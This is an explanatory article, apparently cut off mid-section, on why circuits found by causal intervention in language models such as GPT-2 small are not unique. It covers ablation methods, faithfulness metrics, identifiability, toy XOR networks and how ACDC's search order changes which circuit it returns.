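# Why circuits found by causal intervention in language models are not unique

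## What is a circuit, and what would make it the only right one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. The network is usually a language model, which takes in text and scores every word that could come next. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, so researchers have to work out afterwards what program those numbers implement. They take one narrow task at a time and look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that still does the task when they disable the rest. They find circuits by causal intervention, changing a value inside the network during a run and measuring the effect on the output.

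Several different circuits in one network can pass the same tests on the same task, and so can several different accounts of the algorithm the network runs. People still tend to read a published circuit as *the* mechanism for its task. How much this non-uniqueness matters depends on what the tests require.

### The network as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model and the usual test model in circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

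No head or MLP block overwrites the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

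$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output of that layer (itself a sum over heads), $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output, and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding.

The input to a head in layer 9 is a sum of contributions, one from each earlier component, and an experimenter can replace one contribution while leaving the others alone. The *computational graph* represents these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every downstream component that reads its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of this graph, running from the input to the output, that someone claims carries out a task. Since 32,491 edges have $2^{32491}$ subsets, nobody can try them all, so researchers use shortcuts to search for circuits in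 real language models.

### One task, two prompts

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measures performance by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

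Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They matched it to a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect the repetition, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output.

Experiments on this task need a second prompt to compare with the first. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The first prompt is the *clean* input and the second is the *corrupted* one. They have the same grammar and differ in a single name, so any difference inside the network between the two runs comes from changing that name.

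In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt and replaces the activation at one chosen place with the stored one. If the preference for Mary shrinks, that place carried information that the answer depends on. Patching a node changes what every later component reads from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them reads.

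### Disabling everything else

To test a whole circuit, the experimenter leaves it intact and replaces the activations outside it. This replacement is called an *ablation*, and the experimenter can choose the replacement values in several ways.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's activation with zeros. It is the simplest option, but Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. A circuit that can still do the task when everything outside it is set to zero is a *standalone circuit*. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average over a dataset, which removes whatever varies across that dataset and keeps whatever stays constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the information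 that a name belongs in this slot but removed the information that one name occurs twice. *Resample ablation* uses the value from another input, typically the corrupted prompt. It is activation patching applied to everything outside the circuit, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats the two terms as interchangeable.

A circuit also depends on which parts of the model the experimenter leaves intact. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLP blocks when they tested their 26 heads. In a separate test, they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, and the model could no longer do the task. The heads are therefore sufficient given the MLP blocks, which is a weaker claim than saying that 26 heads "do" IOI.

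### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

*Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model. Let $m$ be the metric, here the logit difference. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model $M$, $m(C)$ for its value with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value with everything ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

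A circuit that recovers the full model's logit difference scores 1, and one that matches the fully ablated model scores 0. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone reaches 3. Under resample ablation with the prompt in which Mary gives the drink, the fully ablated model behaves as it would on that prompt and favors John, say by 4, so $m(\varnothing) = -4$. The circuit scores $(3+4)/(4+4) = 0.875$. If a third person gave the drink in the corrupted prompt, as in the IOI data of Hanna and colleagues, the ablated model's logits for John and Mary would be roughly equal. With $m(\varnothing) = 0$, the same circuit logit difference of 3 scores 0.75. A score can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out heads that push against the right answer.

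Not everyone uses this formula. Wang and colleagues reported the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, which was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56. This is why people usually say their circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance. Others compare whole output distributions instead of the scores for two names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

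Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had not been copying the name before, began to copy it. An account that leaves out these "backup name movers" can be perfectly faithful and still miss part of what the model can use for the task.

So they added *completeness*. A circuit is complete in their sense if, for every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model leave similar performance. The test is strict, and running it in full takes a lot of computation, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Tigges and colleagues say that researchers seldom use it for that reason. Most later work instead ablates the circuit itself and checks that the rest of the model can no longer do the task. *Sheaf Discovery with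 Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) both use this version, and the latter argues that sampling too few subsets makes the original test unreliable. Arora and colleagues apply the faithfulness formula to the rest of the model, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Many studies measure this only by size, reporting the fraction of edges kept. Wang and colleagues used a subtler rule, requiring that each component make a difference once some other set of components is removed. The two criteria can give different results, as a very small example below shows.

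### What "the only right one" would mean

Statisticians call the property at stake *identifiability*. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting $\theta$ of its parameters, and it is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

Suppose we model a measurement as $y = (a+b)x$ plus noise. With enough data, we can estimate the sum $a+b $ as precisely as we like, but we can't determine $a$ and $b$ separately. For example, $a=1, b=4$ makes the same predictions as $a=2, b=3$, so more measurements cannot distinguish them. This is a more serious problem than having too little data, which more measurements would fix.

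*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if exactly one explanation meets a fixed set of validity standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists what must be fixed: which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. The problem is identifiable if one admissible explanation has a lower expected error than all the others. Uniqueness therefore always depends on these choices as well as on the network. For the same network, a limited set of questions can leave dozens of explanations tied for best, where a richer set would leave only one.

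An explanation has a *where*, the circuit, and a *what*, the high-level algorithm that the circuit supposedly runs, and either can fail to be unique. For IOI, the where is a set of 26 heads and the what is an algorithm that drops the repeated name. Someone could propose a different algorithm for the same heads, or locate the same algorithm in different heads. Méloux and colleagues count either as a conflict, because each implies a different causal route from input to output.

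Faithfulness tests where in the network a computation happens. To test which algorithm the network carries out, researchers use *interchange interventions*, which check whether the algorithm's intermediate steps correspond to anything in the network. Researchers first fix an alignment map, which states which activations stand for which values of the algorithm's variables. For example, the variable "the repeated name" has the value John on the clean prompt and Mary on the corrupted prompt. If the algorithm runs on the clean prompt with this variable set to Mary, it outputs John. Researchers then run the network on the clean prompt, replace the activations that the map assigns to this variable with those from the corrupted run, and check whether the network also outputs John. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network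 and the algorithm give the same output.

### Two copies and an OR

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest network in which uniqueness fails, which has two internal nodes, in an appendix. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where $0 < p < 1$. Nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy $X$. The output is $Y = A \text{ OR } B$, which is 1 if at least one node is 1, so the network returns its input.

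There are four candidate circuits, and zero ablation tests each of them:

| Nodes kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Chance of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | p |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With $B$ set to zero, the output is $A \text{ OR } 0 = A = X$. With $A$ set to zero instead, the output is $B$, which also equals $X$. So $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all match the model perfectly. The test has no noise and covers every possible input, so more data would not rule any of them out.

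Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A, B\}$ but leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. No preference that ignores the labels can break the tie, because swapping the labels $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. A search that prunes one node at a time will return whichever copy it tests last.

The tie matters because the surviving circuits support different conclusions. Someone who reports $\{A\}$ as the mechanism will expect the network to fail when $A$ is removed, but it will keep working because $B$ still delivers the input. In this case, preferring small circuits excludes the only candidate that describes the whole network.

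Wang and colleagues had already used a similar example, with two identical circuits feeding an OR, to argue for their extra criteria. The circuit $\{A\}$ fails completeness because removing $A$ leaves it empty, while the full model still works without $A$. $\{B\}$ fails for the same reason, and $\{A, B\}$ passes. $\{A, B\}$ also meets their version of minimality, since $A$ becomes indispensable once $B$ is gone. Interventions on both nodes would also identify $\{A, B\}$ as the circuit. With $X$ at 0, forcing $A$ to 1 rules out $\{B\}$, and forcing $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$. The ambiguity in this tiny system thus comes from requiring only that a circuit be faithful and small, and a researcher who knows where the redundancy is can resolve the ambiguity.

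Nobody has such a diagram for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues compared their preferred 26-head circuit with a "naive" circuit that left out the backup name movers and the heads that push against the right answer. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. When they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, the naive circuit stopped matching the model, but the 26-head circuit mostly still matched it. When they searched greedily for the most damaging subsets, both circuits failed badly. For the 26-head circuit, the gap between the damaged circuit and the damaged model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

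## How many explanations fit a network small enough to check them all?

In a small enough network, a researcher can try every candidate explanation and count the ones that pass. Méloux and colleagues did this with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. They trained the networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data would not improve a test that uses all four.

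The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has 18 connections: six from the inputs to the first layer, nine between the layers, and three to the output. Those connections have $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ subsets, and a computer can easily check them all.

### Three searches in one XOR network

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues began by deleting parts of the network and keeping every circuit with zero *circuit error*, meaning that its answers matched the full network's on every input. They found 85 such circuits.

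They then searched for every way to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation assigns each neuron a gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that turns the neuron's activation into a 0 or a 1. It must satisfy *mapping consistency*, which means that the neurons' 0s and 1s match the gates' outputs on every input. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

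The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers listed candidate algorithms for XOR and, for each one, searched the possible alignment maps between its variables and the network's neurons. They required perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), meaning that every swap of a variable had to have the same effect on the network's answer as on the algorithm's. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect maps, counting only minimal ones, which include no unnecessary neurons.

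The 159 mappings are stronger evidence of ambiguity than the 45,500 interpretations, even though there are far fewer of them. A consistent interpretation only has to describe the activations that occur on the four inputs, while a mapping with perfect IIA also has to predict what happens when an experimenter combines activations from different inputs.

### Two readings of the same two neurons

A network built by hand shows how one circuit can have two incompatible interpretations. It has inputs $A$ and $B$ and two hidden neurons,

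$$u = f(A - B), \qquad v = f(B - A),$$

where $f$ leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. This is a "leaky ReLU", a common activation function. The network answers 1 when $u + v$ exceeds 0.5.

| A | B | u | v | u + v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the network computes XOR. Suppose we count a neuron as "on" when its activation is above 0.5. Then $u$ is on only when $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, $v$ is on only when $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 1, and the output is $u$ OR $v$.

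If the threshold is −0.05 instead, neuron $u$ is on for every input except $A=0, B=1$, so it is the gate "$A$ or not $B$", and $v$ becomes "$B$ or not $A$". The output is then NAND, which returns 0 only when both its inputs are 1. This reading also gives the right answer on all four inputs, and every intermediate value is consistent with its gate.

The readings differ in which neuron indicates that $B$ alone is 1. With the higher threshold, $v$ does so by switching on, and with the lower threshold, $u$ does so by switching off. The consistency test rules out neither reading, but it does rule out some combinations of thresholds. If we use the higher threshold for $u$ and the lower one for $v$, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) give the same pair of intermediate values but require different outputs, so no output gate would work.

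An interchange intervention does distinguish the two readings. When we run the network on $A=1, B=0$ but replace $u$ with its value on (0, 0), which is 0, the sum falls to −0.1 and the answer changes to 0. The OR reading predicts this change. On the NAND reading, $u$ is on for both inputs, so the swap should leave the answer at 1.

Several mappings can have perfect IIA. Suppose we add a second hidden layer whose neurons copy $u$ and $v$. We can assign the variable "$A$ alone is 1" to either $u$ or its copy, and do the same for "$B$ alone is 1" with $v$. All four combinations have perfect IIA. They place the same algorithm at different points along the same two paths, so they are hardly competing explanations of the network. Some of the 159 mappings may differ only in this way. But Méloux and colleagues report that incompatible explanations remained even under the causal tests.

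### Larger networks and harder tasks

The researchers repeated the searches on networks with layers two to five neurons wide. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 at width two to 910,000 at width five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, probably because it had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. But some ambiguity remained, and neither training longer, to a lower loss, nor adding noise during training eliminated it.

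These trends have opposite effects in language models, which are far wider than any of these MLPs but also have to learn far more tasks. We therefore can't extrapolate from the results for single gates to the number of circuits GPT-2 small has for IOI.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They could not check every circuit in this network, so they enumerated only those in its last layers and found 3,209 that worked. Each of these becomes a circuit for the whole network when joined to the unpruned earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits. Any way of pruning the earlier layers that still left a working circuit would add to that number.

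That is a sound lower bound, and it shows that ambiguity also occurs in networks trained on more than four inputs. The argument treats the first half of the network as one block that every circuit contains, so the 3,209 circuits all process the image the same way and differ only in what they do with the result. They could share most of their connections, and we still don't know whether the image processing itself has one explanation or many. "Perfect" is also a weaker claim here than for XOR, because no one can run a network on every possible image.

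### How much the counting rules matter

Some of the ambiguity comes from setting deleted components to 0. In the earlier network with two copies feeding an OR, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie because when one copy is set to 0, the OR's output equals the other copy. Resample ablation with the opposite input would leave only $\{A, B\}$.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeat a common criticism of zero ablation, that it may produce activations that never occurred in training. This criticism applies less to the Boolean MLPs of Méloux and colleagues. Their training loss encourages hidden activations to stay between 0 and 1, so setting a neuron to zero is much like switching a gate off. The 159 mappings also do not depend on deletion, because interchange interventions only use activations that the network produced on some input.

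The number of circuits also depends on how large a circuit may be. Méloux and colleagues applied a sparsity cut-off, which excludes circuits that keep too many of the connections. A looser cut-off would have allowed more circuits, including some that only add a connection that has no effect to a circuit already on the list. The number that pass, 85, therefore doesn't show how many are really different.

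An example from Hadad and colleagues makes it possible to count this effect exactly. Six nodes compute the following values from inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $\oplus$ stands for XOR:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network XORs all six together. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Hadad and colleagues use the example to illustrate four definitions of a minimal circuit. Going through all 64 subsets of the nodes gives these totals:

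| What a circuit must satisfy | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|
| It matches the network on every input | 16 |
| It also has at least one node that it cannot lose (quasi-minimal) | 16 |
| It cannot lose any single node (locally minimal) | 8 |
| It cannot lose any node or group of nodes (subset-minimal) | 5 |
| No working circuit anywhere is smaller (cardinally minimal) | 1 |

Eleven of the 16 circuits are smaller circuits with extra nodes added. The other five are $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Even among these five, $\{v_1\}$ shares no nodes with any of the pairs.

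Choosing the smallest circuit gives a unique answer here, $\{v_1\}$, but not a good description of the network. Deleting $v_2$ from the full network changes its output from $x_2$ to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Readers would not expect that change if they had been told that $v_1$ alone does the task.

The definitions matter in practice because different search algorithms can guarantee different ones. Hadad and colleagues show that a greedy search ends in a locally minimal circuit if it keeps rechecking the remaining components until it can't remove any one of them. In the example, it could stop at $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, because removing any one of these nodes breaks the circuit, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would not.

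The 535.8 interpretations per circuit depend most on the freedom to choose thresholds. A neuron with four different activations on the four inputs can have its threshold in three places, each giving a different gate. Six such neurons allow $3^6 = 729$ combinations before the consistency test excludes any. If the rules fixed every threshold at 0.5, there would be only one combination. In the hand-built network, that combination happens to be the interpretation that also passes the interchange test, but a trained network need not treat 0.5 as the boundary between off and on. Whether a value counts as "on" depends on how later neurons use it, and finding that out requires interventions.

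The choice of gate can also be ambiguous. In the OR reading of the hand-built network, none of the four ordinary inputs turns on both $u$ and $v$, so the data fit an XOR gate at the output equally well. Taking $u$ from the input (1, 0) and $v$ from (0, 1) turns both on, giving a sum of 2 and an answer of 1, which rules out XOR.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* therefore shows that its criteria fail to pick out one explanation, even with complete data. The number of explanations it finds is much less informative, because the count includes both explanations that really disagree and ones that differ only in padding, thresholds or position along the same path. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the fact that a circuit can have several interpretations and an interpretation can fit several circuits. Rather than comparing them one by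 one, it proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent when the whole families of circuits that could implement them are equivalent, so that variants of the same account no longer count as competing explanations.

### Other small networks

A blog post, *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, replicates the finding about circuits in an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons. Unlike in the original experiment, the training loss does not push hidden activations into the range from 0 to 1, so the result does not depend on that feature. Several choices of neurons gave perfect circuits, and many of these did not contain one another, so adding extra neurons to one circuit does not explain the others. Even with the neurons fixed, several choices of connections worked. Some had the same number of connections arranged in different graphs, so preferring fewer connections did not narrow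 the choice to one circuit.

The post then tests the leading circuits on inputs other than the four Boolean ones. For a network trained with noisy inputs, neither noise nor inputs as large as 10 clearly separated the top two circuits. For a network trained almost without noise, one circuit did better under noise and another did better on the larger inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network on noisy inputs. Testing more inputs can therefore reveal differences between circuits without showing which one describes the network better.

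Patching did better in a later post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*. Several circuits tied on whether they could restore the right answer and whether corrupting them destroyed it. Two tests of the rest of the network separated some of them by measuring whether the rest could produce the answer without the circuit and whether corrupting the rest would spoil the answer. The same set of neurons scored best on both tests, but its different sets of connections still tied. This is one toy network tested on four inputs, but it suggests that part of the ambiguity comes from not examining the network outside the circuit.

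*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 paper, examines which conditions produce equivalent circuits in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with Méloux and colleagues. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so they don't look like an effective way to make circuits unique. On simpler tasks, networks had a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. Many circuits can therefore be compatible with one pathway, so the number of circuits is not a reliable count of mechanisms.

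In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. For every subset of the units, they replaced the activations with those from another sequence, rather than deleting them, and checked whether the network carried on as if it had read that other sequence. They computed each subset's success rate exactly, over all 512 combinations of sequences in the test.

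They then asked how many units it took to carry the answer with a success rate above 90%. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. This non-uniqueness differs from the kind in the XOR network because it is across separate networks that behave alike. Finding a two-unit circuit in one of them does not mean that another has one.

In their data, the number of explanations within a network also depends on the threshold. At one point between two training checkpoints, the best set of units beat the 90% threshold by four percentage points, and three sets cleared it. At another point, the margin was two points and two sets cleared it. When the margin was one point or less, only the best set did. The XOR experiments avoid this particular arbitrariness by requiring zero circuit error, but studies of language models nearly always have to accept a circuit that is only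 approximately faithful.

He and colleagues extended the exact count to GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. They tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential attention heads on IOI, copying head outputs between prompts at the last token. At the 90% threshold, the smallest sufficient subset had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. When they searched all 144 heads, they found exactly one sufficient pair in each of those five models. The smallest circuit can therefore be unique in a language model, at least when the question is only which heads carry the answer at the final position. The test leaves the rest of the model running normally and doesn't identify the earlier heads that detect the repeated name, which make up much of the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

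## Why does the same search return different circuits?

GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of attention heads, so He and colleagues could test every pair in the models they studied. It has far too many subsets of edges to test them all, so researchers use search algorithms that keep or drop each edge after one quick measurement. Two runs of such a search on the same model and task can return different circuits, for reasons that depend on how the search works.

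### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the patching experiments that earlier researchers ran by hand. It has four steps:

1. Start with the whole computational graph, $G$. At this point the circuit, $H$, includes everything.
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
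3. At each component, try the incoming edges one by one. To try an edge, replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt (resample ablation), and leave all earlier removals in place.
4. Drop the edge for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H)$ is the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit.

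The search starts at the output and works backward, so it determines which later components matter before it reaches earlier ones. If a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the answer, so the search removes its incoming edges too.

Each decision depends on the earlier ones because the test compares $H_{\text{new}}$ with the graph that remains at that point. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on the total. Since the divergence starts at zero, we know only that its final value is less than $\tau$ times the number of dropped edges. In one IOI run, Conmy and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.00398 and kept 443 of the 32,923 edges in their version of the GPT-2 graph. This gives a bound of $32{,}480 \times 0.00398 \approx 129$, which is far too large to be useful. Most edges change the output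 much less than the threshold allows, but the finished circuit still needs a separate check.

ACDC also tests each edge only once. Hadad and colleagues proved a guarantee of local minimality for searches that keep rechecking what is left, so it does not cover ACDC. For example, ACDC may keep an edge from a head and later remove everything that feeds the head. The head then produces its corrupted value whether or not the circuit includes the edge. Conmy and colleagues removed such edges from their main IOI circuit after the search.

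### Which of two copies survives

In the network with two copies and an OR, the visiting order affects the result. Nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$, and the output is $A \text{ OR } B$. Suppose $X$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the threshold is small enough for ACDC to keep any edge whose removal changes the answer.

| Clean X | Corrupted X | Order | First test | Second test | Circuit |
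|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, then B | 0 OR 1 = 1, drop A | 0 OR 0 = 0, keep B | {B} |
| 1 | 0 | B, then A | 1 OR 0 = 1, drop B | 0 OR 0 = 0, keep A | {A} |
| 0 | 1 | A, then B | 1 OR 0 = 1, keep A | 0 OR 1 = 1, keep B | {A, B} |
| 0 | 1 | B, then A | 0 OR 1 = 1, keep B | 1 OR 0 = 1, keep A | {A, B} |

In the first two rows, ACDC drops whichever copy it tests first, because the other copy still delivers the 1. The second copy then has no backup, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues reported this limitation themselves. They built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC found only one of the heads.

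Now suppose a network has $k$ such pairs and needs a 1 from every pair to give its answer. ACDC keeps one copy from each pair, so it can return any of $2^k$ circuits. Ten pairs give 1,024 circuits, all the same size and equally faithful on this test. If we choose the visiting order at random, two runs will agree on about five of the ten pairs, which gives an overlap (IoU) of about 5/15, or one third. As we add runs, the edges common to all of them quickly disappear. Over twenty runs, the chance that a given pair yields the same copy every time is $2^{-19}$, or about one in 500,000.

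The last two rows of the table swap the clean and corrupted values. The clean answer is now 0, and a 1 from either copy changes it, so ACDC keeps both copies regardless of the order in which it tests them. With an AND gate, ACDC instead keeps both inputs when the clean value is 1 and only one when it is 0. A search in both directions that kept every edge found in either direction would therefore recover both inputs of either gate.

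Researchers usually search in only one direction. The corrupted IOI prompts of Conmy and colleagues name three different people, so no name is repeated. If several heads detect the repeated name and one detection is enough, ACDC uses these prompts to switch the detectors off one at a time, as in the first two rows, and would find one detector but miss the others.

### Reordering the heads of GPT-2

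The heads within a layer run in parallel, and renumbering them would not change the model's output, but ACDC has to visit them in some order. Conmy and colleagues treat this order as a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher picks before the run. They mostly visited heads from the highest-numbered to the lowest. On one task, in which a two-layer model repeats a sequence it has already seen (completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"), they got better results with the reverse order.

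Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested how much the order matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. They changed only the order of the heads within each layer between runs, keeping the order of the layers fixed and the threshold at 0.00398.

| | Resample ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edges found in every run | 174 | 302 |
| Edges found in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |
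| Average edges per circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues removed the prompts that the full model got wrong, so the full model scores 100%.

Under resample ablation, about half of an average circuit appears in every run, so the order has a large effect on which edges ACDC keeps but doesn't fully determine them. An edge that survives every reordering is probably hard to replace with another. Under zero ablation, only about 14% of an average circuit appears in every run. These circuits are also six times as large, perhaps because ACDC has to keep many edges just to supply the constant offsets that zero ablation removes.

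Chen and colleagues conclude that ACDC's circuits are not uniquely determined. This is true of ACDC's output, but the test does not show that all the circuits are equally good. On average, the circuits get about 9% of the prompts wrong, and some search orders may produce worse circuits than others. In the OR network, by contrast, every order produces a perfect circuit.

Repeated runs can differ for reasons other than search order. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports noisy ACDC extractions from Pythia, a family of open language models, and suggests that small differences between prompts can change which redundant edges ACDC keeps.

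### Changing the threshold or the metric

Changing the threshold or the metric changes the test for a good circuit, but changing the search order does not. With a threshold of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues found an IOI circuit of nine heads, all of which belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. With a lower threshold of 0.00398, they also found heads that push against the right answer and several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

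When the search instead maximises the logit difference, at every threshold it drops the heads that make the right answer less likely, because removing them raises the score.

A third option is to match the full model's logit difference, in which case the order in which the search tests heads matters even without redundant copies. Suppose a head helps the right answer. If the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, removing the head brings the two closer, so the search drops it. If the circuit's is already below the model's, removing the head widens the gap, so the search keeps it. In an early experiment with ACDC on IOI, Conmy and colleagues saw the circuit's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0 during one run. They report 4.11 for the full model, which is within that range, so whether the search kept a head could depend on when it tested that head.

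Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from all other edges, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On the "Greater-Than" task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the task's own metric. They warn that the known circuits, which researchers identified, probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones, so a low score does not prove that ACDC found a bad circuit.

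Another of their tasks shows that some of these differences provide little evidence about uniqueness. In it, a four-layer model with 1,377 edges has to fill in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Search objective | Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
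| Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The full model's logit difference is 0.48, but the 34-edge circuit gives wrong names higher scores than correct ones on average. It therefore does not compete with the 258-edge circuit as an explanation of how the model gets the answer right. These circuits reflect different trade-offs between size and accuracy, and they would differ even in a network without redundancy.

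### Scoring all the edges at once

Some methods have no visiting order at all. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge separately and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest effects. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\bigg|_{x},$$

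where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $a_u$ the output of $u$. The gradient on the right measures how much the metric $m$ responds to a small change in what $v$ reads. EAP multiplies this by the actual change, as if the response stayed the same all the way.

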